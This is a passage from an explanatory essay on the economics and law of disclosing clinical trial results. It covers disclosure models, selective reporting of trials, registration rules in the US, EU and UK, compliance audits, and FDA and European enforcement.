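*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. The seller may stay silent about how many apples are in a box but may not lie. Each box holds up to 100, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller labels a box as containing at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

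In the process economists call unravelling, the drug company with the best trial result publishes it first. The companies still silent now have worse drugs on average, so the one with the next best result publishes too, to avoid being judged by that average. This continues until only the company with the worst result is left, and it has nothing to gain by publishing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. If real markets worked this way, a law against lying would make compulsory disclosure unnecessary.

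Both results depend on strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows the truth, and they can check any claim after the sale at no cost. Milgrom's buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. Doctors in 2000 couldn't detect withheld results, because they often didn't know that a trial existed, and they saw too few patients to check a claim about heart attacks.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports only the most favourable ones. This is closer to the position of a busy doctor reading abstracts, although Milgrom's buyer, unlike the doctor, knows how much is missing.

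### When buyers cannot tell whether a result exists

Unravelling fails if some sellers have no information to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed this for company managers and their shareholders. A manager who gives no earnings forecast may be hiding a bad one or may not have one, and shareholders cannot tell which. Managers with bad news can therefore keep quiet without revealing that they have it.

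Suppose that 50 of 100 new drugs are good and 50 are bad, and that a company has a clear trial result with probability 0.6, whatever the quality of its drug. Companies publish only favourable results.

| | Good drug | Bad drug |
|---|---|---|
| Company has a result | 30 (published) | 30 (hidden) |
| Company has no result | 20 (silent) | 20 (silent) |

Doctors see no published results for 70 drugs, of which 20 are good, so a drug with no published results has a 20/70, or about 29%, chance of being good. If a drug known to be good is worth 100 and a bad one is worth nothing, a well-informed buyer would pay 29 for a drug with no published results. A company with bad results therefore earns 29 by hiding them and nothing by publishing them. This lowers the price that companies with untested drugs receive to 29. Their drugs have an even chance of being good and would otherwise sell for 50.

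More generally, if q is the probability that the drug is good and x is the probability that the company has a result, the probability that the drug is good given silence is:

q(1 − x) / (1 − qx)

This falls to 9% when x is 0.9 and to zero (full unravelling) when x is 1. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) extends the analysis and finds the same partial disclosure whenever investors are unsure what managers know.

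If registration is compulsory, buyers can see that 60 of the 100 drugs have had a trial. The companies publish 30 good results, so buyers know that the other 30 are bad. For the 40 drugs without an entry, the probability that a drug is good returns to 50%. Compulsory registration therefore reveals all the bad results, even without a duty to report them, because buyers can now tell a withheld result from a trial that never took place.

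In practice, a registered trial may be unfinished or inconclusive. If one in five is inconclusive, a drug whose registered trial goes unreported still has a 17% chance of being good, and a company with bad results can again pass for one with an inconclusive trial. In Song and colleagues' surveys, researchers often blamed a lack of time for not publishing, which suggests that many unreported trials would have an innocent explanation. A deadline for results makes such explanations harder to use. Registration also has to be compulsory and happen before the results are known, or companies will register only the trials that succeed.

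### One success out of twenty trials

The models so far assume that each company runs at most one trial. A company that can run several in secret has a further advantage. At the usual 5% threshold, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in its favour and the same chance of producing one against it. If the company runs 20 independent trials of such a drug, the chance of at least one significant favourable result is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

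The company can then publish a real trial with accurate numbers and still mislead the reader by leaving out the others. Suppose a good drug succeeds in half of its trials, roughly as the antidepressants did, and the reader starts with even odds that this drug is good. A success in the only trial raises that probability to 95%. If the company was prepared to run up to 20 trials and stop at the first success, the same published paper should raise it to only about 72%. If a register shows that 12 earlier trials of the drug all failed, the probability drops below 1%.

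A buyer who cannot see failed trials can require more successful ones. If a company can run up to 20 trials, requiring two favourable results instead of one cuts a useless drug's chance of meeting the requirement from 40% to about 9%. *The Whole Truth?* analyses a buyer who sets such a requirement. It discourages sellers of poor products from starting to test, but makes the sellers who do test spend more on it. Companies with good drugs therefore pay for extra testing because other companies can hide failures.

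Few companies would run 20 large trials of a useless drug, because at the median phase 3 cost of $21.4 million each, the trials would cost about $430 million. Small trials are cheaper, and measuring many outcomes within one trial, as in Study 329, costs almost nothing extra. Repeating a test on an AI model can also be cheap.

### Why compulsion might reduce testing

The main economic argument against compulsory disclosure is that a company has less reason to look for information if it must publish whatever it finds. Steven Shavell made this point in 1994, and Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) developed it into a comparison of compulsory and voluntary disclosure.

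In a simple example, an approved drug is worth 100 to the company if buyers know it is good, 0 if they know it is bad and 50 if they don't know. The drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and a test costs 10. Buyers are naive and draw no conclusion from the company's silence.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales if the test finds the drug good | 100 | 100 |
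| Sales if the test finds the drug bad | 50 (hidden) | 0 |
| Average sales after testing | 75 | 50 |
| Average minus cost of test | 65 | 40 |
| Sales without testing | 50 | 50 |
| Gain from testing | +15 | −10 |

In this model, the company tests its drug only if disclosure is voluntary. Compulsory disclosure therefore leaves doctors with no results, when they would otherwise have seen the favourable ones.

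However, the company gains under voluntary disclosure by overcharging. The average drug is worth 50, but the company collects 75 on average because half the time it sells a worthless drug for 50. In effect, naive buyers fund the extra research by paying for worthless drugs.

Sceptical buyers make testing more attractive still. If they expect the company to test and treat silence as proof of a bad drug, a company that does not test earns nothing, while one that does earns 40 on average after costs. Under a compulsory rule, buyers assume that a silent company has not tested, so its drug sells for 50 again. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsion both lowers the profit from testing and raises the profit from not testing.

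They conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the information companies have, while voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason to acquire more. They could not find a simple rule for telling which effect is larger.

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers learn the results of the extra testing only when they are favourable, which is an important limit on the claimed benefit of this approach. A patient deciding whether to take Vioxx would gain nothing from an additional trial that found heart attacks if Merck did not disclose it. A company that learned privately of a serious danger might stop selling the drug, a possibility the model leaves out. But in terms of what doctors will learn, the case against compulsory disclosure is stronger for trials that might show a new benefit than for trials that might reveal a harm.

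### When companies test anyway

Mandatory disclosure does not deter testing if success is valuable enough. In the example, suppose that proof of a good drug makes it the standard treatment and raises its value from 100 to 140. A company that must publish everything then earns 70 on average from testing, or 60 after costs, compared with 50 without a test. Testing is the more profitable choice whenever the value of a proven drug is above 120. A company can also use a result to set a better price, so information always has some value to the companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model, even under mandatory disclosure, though usually less than its value to society.

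A duty to test removes the problem. If the law forbids a company to sell an untested drug, that drug is worth 0 instead of 50. Testing and publishing then earns the company 40 on average after costs, while refusing to test earns nothing. Medicines regulators already impose this duty before approval, so the argument against compulsory disclosure is weak for trials that support an application and stronger for later studies that the company can choose not to run.

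Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better system if governments could regulate testing perfectly. They doubt that governments can, because regulators have to know which tests to require. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. Mattresses must resist a flame for 30 minutes, but nobody has to test whether the smoke is poisonous. A drug regulator could likewise require a trial of stomach bleeding but not one large enough to detect heart attacks.

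Lawsuits could in principle replace disclosure rules. If a company had to compensate every injured customer in full, whether or not it had been careless, buyers would not need to know the risk because the price would reflect it. Voluntary and compulsory disclosure are then equivalent in the model. This model fits drugs poorly, because patients often cannot prove what caused their illness and no payment fully compensates for a death. If companies are liable only for carelessness, the choice between voluntary and compulsory disclosure matters as much as it would without liability.

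### Two models of research and trials

Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) models a company that can run a series of studies and choose which ones to report, while buyers cannot see how many it ran. If buyers expect ten studies and see six, they suspect that the other four went badly. The company therefore has to run and report all ten to prove its honesty, which leaves it worse off than if buyers could see how many studies it ran.

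In this model, a company under voluntary disclosure does extra research and withholds nothing. The extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can do harm by making it unnecessary. Henry also identifies cases in which the company withholds evidence, and compulsory disclosure looks better in those cases.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled trial registers and results databases separately, focusing mainly on trials of drugs already on the market. In their model, a company decides whether to pay for one trial, which may come out positive, negative or inconclusive. The company can hide the result but not forge it. They assume profits rise with the buyer's confidence in the drug.

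The next table applies their formulas to the earlier example, in which the drug has a 50% chance of being good and a trial has a 60% chance of giving a clear answer. Profit is 100 times the square of the probability that the drug is good, so a drug with a 50% chance earns 25 and a proven one earns 100. Each figure in the table is the most the company would pay to run the trial.

| Rules | Buyers expect a trial and distrust silence | Buyers take silence at face value |
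|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 23 |
| Compulsory register only | 11 | 11 |
| Compulsory register and results database | 15 | 15 |
| Voluntary results database only | 40 | 23 |

In the example of a register with a database, a trial has a 30% chance of proving the drug good (profit 100), a 30% chance of proving it bad (profit 0) and a 40% chance of being inconclusive (profit 25). The average profit is therefore 40. A company with no entry in the register earns 25, because everyone can see that it ran no trial. The company will therefore pay up to 15, the difference, to run one.

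With a compulsory trial register but no results database, a company can still withhold a bad result because buyers cannot distinguish it from an inconclusive one. Buyers therefore value a drug less whenever its trial result is unreported, even if the trial was inconclusive, which further discourages companies from running trials. A results database lets a company prove that its trial was inconclusive, so buyers can infer that a company that posts nothing had a bad result. Dahm and colleagues show that this reveals every result even when posting is voluntary, provided that registration is compulsory and companies cannot disguise a failure in a database entry.

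In their model, a voluntary register has no effect because companies do not register their trials. Registering would gain a company nothing and would expose it to suspicion if the results never appeared.

Under a voluntary database without a register, sceptical buyers assume that any company with an empty entry has run a trial and failed. A company that doesn't run a trial therefore loses all its sales, so it will pay up to 40 to run one. When buyers are sceptical in this way, Dahm and colleagues prefer this system to any other because it encourages trials and reveals all the results. But buyers can form the right suspicions only if they know how good the trial is, how likely the drug was, before the trial, to work, and how profits depend on the drug's reputation. If they don't expect a trial, the database has no effect.

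Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to combining a compulsory register with a database when buyers are less sophisticated. This combination deters some trials, but mostly those of drugs buyers are already fairly sure about. It would also discourage "seeding trials", which companies run mainly to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug.

How much a compulsory register deters trials depends heavily on how profit rises with confidence. If profit rose in proportion to confidence, the register would stop every trial in this model, even ones that cost nothing to run, because the possible gains and losses would cancel out. Dahm and colleagues think that real profits rise faster than that, and cite a finding that the top tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value of all new drugs. This support is indirect, since a drug may also earn more because more people have the disease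 it treats.

Henry, like Dahm and colleagues, concludes that compulsory disclosure can reduce research, and that buyers who distrust silence can obtain much of the information without compulsion. The reception of Study 329 and the stockpiling of Tamiflu suggest that real buyers are less suspicious than those in the models. In laboratory versions of the disclosure game, people playing the buyer are also not sceptical enough, and sellers profit by withholding bad news. The right-hand column of the table is therefore probably more realistic for ordinary doctors, which favours a compulsory register with results over a voluntary database.

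All these models treat published results as true, so they cover missing trials much better than altered ones. A register entry that did not precisely name the planned primary outcome would not have stopped the Study 329 paper from presenting a different one.

### Predictions that researchers can test

If compulsory disclosure deters research, companies should start fewer trials after a disclosure law takes effect, with a larger fall in optional studies than in those regulators require. Researchers can test this by counting trials before and after the change. Wang (2024) reports that sponsors with a larger informational advantage to lose were less inclined to start new trials under disclosure requirements. This fits the prediction, but for a different reason. These sponsors feared that rivals would learn from their results, whereas companies in the models worry about how customers will react.

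Kao (2022) finds that drug companies in more competitive markets are less likely to publish trial results, again probably because competitors read them too. Grossman expected the opposite, that good sellers in a competitive market would disclose so that buyers could tell them from bad ones. A model with only a company and its buyers leaves out the risk of informing competitors, and so overstates how much companies will disclose voluntarily.

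If companies select results after seeing them, trials not registered in advance should show a jump in the number of results just past the threshold for significance. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) reports such a jump among these trials.

The assumption about buyers can also be tested. If doctors treat missing results as a bad sign, they should prescribe less of a drug once the results of a registered trial are overdue. If prescriptions do not change, the doctors are closer to the naive buyers, and the case for relying on voluntary disclosure is weak.

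It is much harder to test whether compulsory disclosure makes patients better off overall. Researchers can count the results that a law makes public, but to weigh them against the trials it deterred, they would have to estimate what those trials would have found.

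## What the law requires and how many sponsors comply

Many sponsors do not obey disclosure rules, although the economists' models assume that companies do. American law has required sponsors to post trial results since 2007, and European law has since 2022. Between a fifth and a third of the results due on the American register are missing, as are about two-fifths of those due on the new European one. Universities and hospitals miss the deadline more often than drug companies, and regulators have hardly ever punished anyone for missing it.

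### How reporting became compulsory

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of trials to help patients with serious or life-threatening illnesses find experimental treatments. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and listed trials that were recruiting, but sponsors did not have to add the results.

Medical journals then gave sponsors a reason to register every trial. In September 2004, a few weeks after GSK settled with New York over its paroxetine trials, the ICMJE's editors announced that they would refuse to publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes that the rule applied from 2005. The editors had no legal power, but companies want papers in leading journals. A company starting a trial does not yet know whether it will want to publish the result,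 so it has to register every trial to keep that option open. The rule does not influence sponsors with no interest in publishing, and it gives nobody a reason to post results.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond phase 1. It also required them to post results, which the register began to accept in 2008, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. At first, the duty to post results applied in practice only to FDA-approved products. The Final Rule, a regulation in effect since 18 January 2017, extended it to unapproved products. In principle, this filled one of the gaps in Turner's comparisons, because a company that abandons a drug must still post its phase 2 and phase 3 results. Sponsors must also upload the protocol and statistical analysis plan, so readers can check whether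 the reported outcomes match the planned ones.

### One trial in the American system

The law covers only "applicable clinical trials". *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the conditions for drug trials. The trial must be beyond phase 1. It must compare the drug with something, which can be each patient's own condition before treatment. It must also have a link to the United States: at least one American site, FDA permission to test the drug on people, or a drug made in America and exported for the study.

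The company must register the trial no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols. Journal editors set an earlier deadline, so a company that hopes to publish has to register sooner than the law requires.

Results are due within one year of the "primary completion date", the day on which doctors examine the last participant for the primary outcome. The company may follow patients for years afterwards to measure other outcomes, but this does not postpone the deadline for the primary outcome results.

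It can get more time in three ways, all of which it must use before the deadline passes.

- It can certify that the drug is still unapproved and in development, or that it is seeking approval for a new use. This delays the deadline by up to two years, though the results fall due sooner if the FDA approves the drug in the meantime.
- It can ask for an extension for "good cause". A natural disaster at a trial site might qualify, and so might the risk that announcing the main result would bias measurements that are still under way.
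- In extraordinary circumstances it can ask for a waiver, on grounds of public health or national security.

A company with a certificate can legally keep trial results for an unapproved drug off the register for about three years after primary completion.

Once the sponsor submits its results, staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, check the entry and may send it back for correction, and some entries never pass this check. A sponsor can also cancel its submission before the check is complete. The University of Oxford team that audits the register puts such trials in a separate category, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*.

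If a sponsor doesn't submit results, the FDA can send a "pre-notice", a letter asking the sponsor to look into the matter. The FDA begins a further review 30 days later and may then issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. The sponsor has another 30 days to correct the violation before the FDA can impose daily fines.

One actual case took much longer than 60 days. In March 2026 the FDA sent a pre-notice to Duchesnay, a Canadian company that had tested its drug Diclegis for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in June 2022 but never finished submitting them. The FDA sent a noncompliance letter in October 2026, seven months after the pre-notice and more than four years after Duchesnay entered the results, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

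The statute allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the sponsor leaves a violation uncorrected after the 30-day deadline. Inflation adjustments have since raised the daily maximum to $15,107, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A company that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $5.5 million. That is roughly a quarter of the median cost of a company's phase 3 trial, and about 0.2% of what Merck earned annually from Vioxx in its best years. The fine would hurt a small biotechnology firm or a university far more than a company protecting a best-selling drug.

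The government has other powers that could harm sponsors more. It can withhold research grants. A company applying to sell a drug must also certify on a form that it has complied with the register's rules, and knowingly making a false statement on that form is a crime. In *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Hogan Lovells considers prosecution highly unlikely but points out that a company with missing results may be unable to sign the form.

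### The European and British rules

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules apply from | January 2017 | January 2022 | April 2026 |
| Registration | Up to 21 days after the first participant enrols | Through the application for approval | Before the first participant joins |
| Results due | One year after primary completion | One year after the trial ends | One year after the trial ends |
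| Summary in plain language | Not required | Required on the register | Sponsor must offer one to participants |

In the European Union, a sponsor applies for permission to run a trial through the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), which is also the public register, so a company cannot lawfully start a drug trial without registering it. Britain's health research authority has registered new drug trials automatically since 2022. American sponsors have to create the register entry separately.

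European sponsors may also have to disclose the full clinical study report, which is supposed to become public after regulators decide on a company's application to sell the drug. The Cochrane reviewers of Tamiflu struggled to obtain reports of this kind. The first clinical study reports had appeared in CTIS by May 2026, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Einblicke in Arzneimittelstudien* (2026).

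But each member state enforces the rules on its own territory, and the fines are small. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* that most national maximums were between €25,000 and €50,000, with Belgium's the highest at €250,000. Citeline, a company that sells disclosure services to sponsors, found no case in which a European regulator had punished anyone for results missing from CTIS.

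### What American sponsors need not disclose

Most of the 500,000 or more studies on ClinicalTrials.gov do not have to post results, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. The exemptions cover phase 1 drug trials, small feasibility studies of medical devices, trials of behavioural treatments, and observational studies, in which researchers do not assign anyone to a treatment. A trial with no American link is also exempt, even if American doctors prescribe the drug.

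The phase 1 exemption makes commercial sense, because rivals could learn from early results what a company is working on, while those results provide little evidence of whether the drug helps patients. But they also contain the first evidence of harm in people, and FDAAA does not require a company to post that evidence, even if the company drops the drug because of it.

Sponsors also do not have to post results for a trial that ended before 18 January 2017 if the FDA has never approved the product. The government once read the law as exempting these older trials even if the FDA approved the product later, but a federal court rejected that reading in 2020.

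Even for the trials it covers, the law does not require sponsors to release patient-level data or the full study report. In a reply to campaigners who wanted stricter enforcement, the FDA (2024) wrote that one generally cannot judge a product's safety or efficacy from a single trial's entry in the register.

Since July 2025 the FDA has also published the complete response letters it sends to companies when it declines to approve their drugs. The first batch contained more than 200 letters, mostly about products it later approved. One concerned Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug Kisunla, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. In September 2025 the agency said it would publish new letters soon after sending them, including those about drugs that remain unapproved.

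Outsiders can now compare a company's press release about a rejection with the FDA's reasons. Lurie and colleagues could once do this only from inside the agency. Companies object that a letter about an unapproved drug contains confidential information. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued at a conference in June 2026 that publishing such letters breaks the FDA's own regulations and the federal law on how agencies act, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*. Unlike the register, this policy is the agency's choice, so a future commissioner could reverse it.

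### What the audits found

Researchers audit compliance by identifying the registered trials that the law covers and that are past their deadline, then counting how many have reported results.

Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were very likely covered by the 2007 act. Sponsors had posted results for 13.4% within a year of the trial ending and for 38.3% by September 2013. These figures understate compliance because the researchers could not tell from the register which sponsors had a lawful reason to wait. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that about four-fifths of industry trials had reported results or had such a reason, compared with about half or fewer of other trials.

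The Final Rule made it easier to tell which trials' results were due. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used software to search the whole register and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. So many of the sponsors that missed the deadline were late by weeks or months, which matters much less to doctors than never reporting.

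The same team's website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, repeats the audit every few weeks. In 2026 it showed 21.5% of due results as missing, according to TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency. The FDA put the figure at 29.6% in April.

The two figures differ partly because nobody outside the government has a list of the trials the law covers, so the Oxford team has to infer it from public data. The team also assumes that every certificate of delay lasts the full two years, and it allows a 30-day grace period, so it will sometimes treat an overdue trial as not yet due. The FDA can consult confidential files, but it did not publish its method or the period it examined. Citeline thinks the FDA's analysis led it to send reminders to some sponsors that had valid certificates or whose results were still in the quality check. The true figure could lie between the two.

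In 2018, an Oxford group checked 7,274 trials on the older EU register. A European Commission guideline had called for results to be posted there within 12 months, but sponsors had reported results for only 49.5% of the trials, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. The group's article, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, describes so many errors and contradictions in the register that even regulators might have been unable to tell whether some trials had complied.

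*Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (2026), the first audit of the new European register, CTIS, reports that sponsors had posted results on time for 116 of the 234 trials then due and late for another 20. They had posted nothing of substance for the other 98. Bruckner, the lead author and founder of TranspariMED, had expected only a handful of missing trials. The 234 trials were the first to fall due among more than 8,400 on the register, so compliance may improve as sponsors get used to the system.

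| Audit | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13,327 | 13% | 38% |
| US, DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 4,209 | 41% | 64% |
| US, TrialsTracker, 2026 | – | – | 78.5% |
| US, FDA, 2026 | – | – | 70.4% |
| EU, older register, 2018 | 7,274 | – | 49.5% |
| EU, new register, 2026 | 234 | 50% | 58% |

American compliance has clearly improved, though by less than the last column suggests. The 2015 audit included some trials whose results were not legally due. A running total also rises whenever a sponsor clears an old backlog, even if the sponsor still reports new trials late.

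### Companies and universities

Drug companies comply better than universities in nearly every large audit. Anderson and colleagues found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 17% of industry-funded trials, compared with 8% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 6% of those with other government or academic funding. In DeVito and colleagues' audit, the odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for companies than for universities, hospitals and charities. The older EU register had results for 68% of commercial trials and 11% of the rest. *Results reporting for clinical trials led by medical universities and university hospitals* (Nilsonne, Wieschowski and colleagues, 2025) found that results from Nordic institutions were also often late or missing.

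Experience and staff probably explain much of the difference in compliance between companies and universities. A large company runs many trials and employs people to meet the deadlines, while at a university the task may fall to a single doctor who has moved on to another study. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites a 2018 survey in which only 43% of American academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35% had one on reporting results. DeVito and colleagues also found that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few.

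These figures count against the view that commercial motives cause most missing results. A professor with no financial stake in a drug has little to gain by hiding a trial of it. But the percentage of trials reported doesn't show which results are missing. A company could post 95% of its results on time, hold back the one trial that would damage its best-selling product, and still rank near the top of the league table.

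### What a missing result means

When the FDA announced its 29.6% figure, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, blamed companies for suppressing bad news. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise sponsors, accept in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that a few sponsors may hide results on purpose, but say that most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who should report, or a sponsor that has gone out of business. Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that some researchers do not know about the duty and think only of publishing in a journal. These lawyers have clients to defend, but their account fits the surveys in which researchers most often blamed a lack of time.

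Nobody can tell how many missing results are unfavourable without seeing them, so an audit cannot settle the argument. Results missing from the register may still be public. The Oxford team counts a trial as unreported even if its results have appeared in a journal, because the law requires sponsors to post results on the register whatever else they publish. The team defends this rule by arguing that journal articles are often less complete than register entries, especially about harms.

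It is hard to tell from a missing entry why a sponsor failed to report. Acceleron Pharma received the FDA's first formal notice in April 2021, after failing to answer an earlier letter. According to RAPS, it submitted the trial's negative results within a day of the notice, so it evidently already had them. The company may have been hiding the results, or it may have neglected to report on a failed drug until the FDA threatened a fine.

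### What a posted result is worth

Auditors usually credit sponsors for posting a document without checking its contents. Bruckner's team opened the files in the European register and found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on some or all of the primary outcomes, the number of participants, or both. The team could not tell from some of them whether the trial had recruited any patients. CTIS accepts results as PDF files, and Bruckner concludes that regulators had never looked inside them.

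Formindep (2026), a French group campaigning for medical independence, lists French-supervised trials with problems. Six of them had no scientific results document, and nine had one that lacked key data. An auditor who only counted uploads would have missed more than half of these failures.

It is harder for sponsors to get by with an empty file on the American register, because they have to fill in a fixed set of tables and library staff check them. Even so, *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that only half of the completed trials with results there gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first primary outcome. A statistician can often calculate these from the figures for each group, but most doctors will not.

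Posted figures may also differ from published ones. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for phase 3 trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. A discrepancy can be trivial, and the comparison alone does not establish which version is right, but someone who reads only the journal article would not know that the figures differ.

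In July 2026, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported on 88 trials that companies had promised, or the FDA had required, when it approved their drugs. Sponsors had completed most of these trials and published the results somewhere, so companies can meet such duties when the regulator attaches them to a particular drug. However, they had published safety findings less often than efficacy findings.

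### Ten notices and no recorded fine

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 registered trials. The messages asked them to comply voluntarily, before the agency took any formal step. In the previous 13 years the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices, or about 18 a year, by Wicks and Clissold's count.

Formal notices are even rarer. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021. They went to five fairly small companies, a foundation and two individual doctors. The page listed no fines.

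Little has followed the March messages so far. Makary had left the agency by June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two small companies, Duchesnay and Addex, bringing the known total to ten, or about one for every 300 trials covered by the messages.

European regulators are also relying on reminders. In June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other health groups asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to put the missing results on its management board's agenda. The regulators replied on 2 July in the EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). They said that the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS) now emails sponsors about their obligations and that national authorities can track late results. By the end of 2026 they also plan to publish quarterly figures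 on how many trials have results. They said member states were considering "further measures" but did not mention fines.

### Should regulators impose fines?

In 2024, the FDA defended its gentle approach to enforcement when it answered a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group. UAEM had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year, quicker formal notices, and fines for sponsors that still refused to comply. The agency rejected all three requests but agreed to publish its pre-notices. Robert Califf, its commissioner at the time, had co-authored the 2015 audit that showed how few sponsors complied.

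The FDA's main argument was that enforcement takes a lot of staff time. To fine a sponsor, it must prove the violation, arrange witnesses and give the sponsor a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. Even before sending a pre-notice, staff have to read confidential files to determine whether the law covers a trial, because no software can reliably identify covered trials. The same staff could be checking whether sponsors are running trials safely. The agency added that letters usually work. By December 2023 it had issued five formal notices and resolved all of them without a fine.

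It also cited more than 430 inspections since 2017, which had found few breaches of the register's rules. Yet a fifth or more of all results are missing. The inspectors may have mostly visited sponsors that comply anyway, such as companies preparing to apply for approval.

Letters seem to improve compliance among the sponsors that receive them. Acceleron's response is one example, and TranspariMED called reminders by six European regulators "remarkably successful". Letters from campaigners, who have no power to punish, seem to achieve less. UAEM wrote to 39 sponsors with poor records, and their average compliance rose by 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). Some sponsors' compliance fell, and the analysis had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the letters.

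If the FDA relies on letters, a sponsor can wait for one before posting its results. A sponsor that posts within 30 days of a formal notice avoids the daily fines, however many years late it is, and most sponsors will never receive a notice. The sensible commercial choice for a company with an unfavourable result is therefore to do nothing until the FDA writes. Critics want a few well-publicised fines because these would change that calculation for every sponsor, including those the agency has no time to pursue.

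Fines could also do damage. Universities have the worst records, so they would pay many of the fines, and the money might come out of research. Sponsors afraid of being fined might upload whatever they had, as some in Europe seem to have done without any threat. The FDA could limit both problems by starting with large, repeated offenders and by treating an empty entry as a missing one. It already says it gives priority to frequent offenders.

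UAEM and the FDA also disagree about which trials matter most. UAEM would start with approved drugs that many patients already take. The FDA gives priority to unapproved products, because doctors can read about approved ones on the label and in the agency's published reviews. This reasoning is fair for the trials in a company's original application, but the register may be the only public source for later studies that never reach the FDA.

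Congress could make enforcement easier by simplifying the law. TranspariMED blames much of the FDA's inaction on a statute so badly written that officials have to investigate each trial to find out whether the law covers it. If every drug trial had to report results, or if sponsors had to declare covered trials at registration, software could find the overdue ones and send letters to their sponsors.

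## What changed after registration became compulsory

The American register is missing at least a fifth of the results due, but it holds results for thousands of trials that sponsors could once have withheld. Researchers comparing trials from before and after the rules took effect have found that sponsors now publish more of their failed trials. They have had much more trouble showing that the rules caused this, because lawsuits, journal policies and medical care were all changing in the same years.

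### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

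ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier 30. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and then present the one with the best result as the primary outcome. The later trials offer some support for this, since in 12 of the 25 the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, close to the share of successes before 2000.

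But a trial registered before publication may have been registered after it started. By the dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the register opened, two of them as early as 1991. The register can't have stopped anyone from changing outcomes in the 1990s, though it may have made researchers keep to a plan when they wrote up the results.

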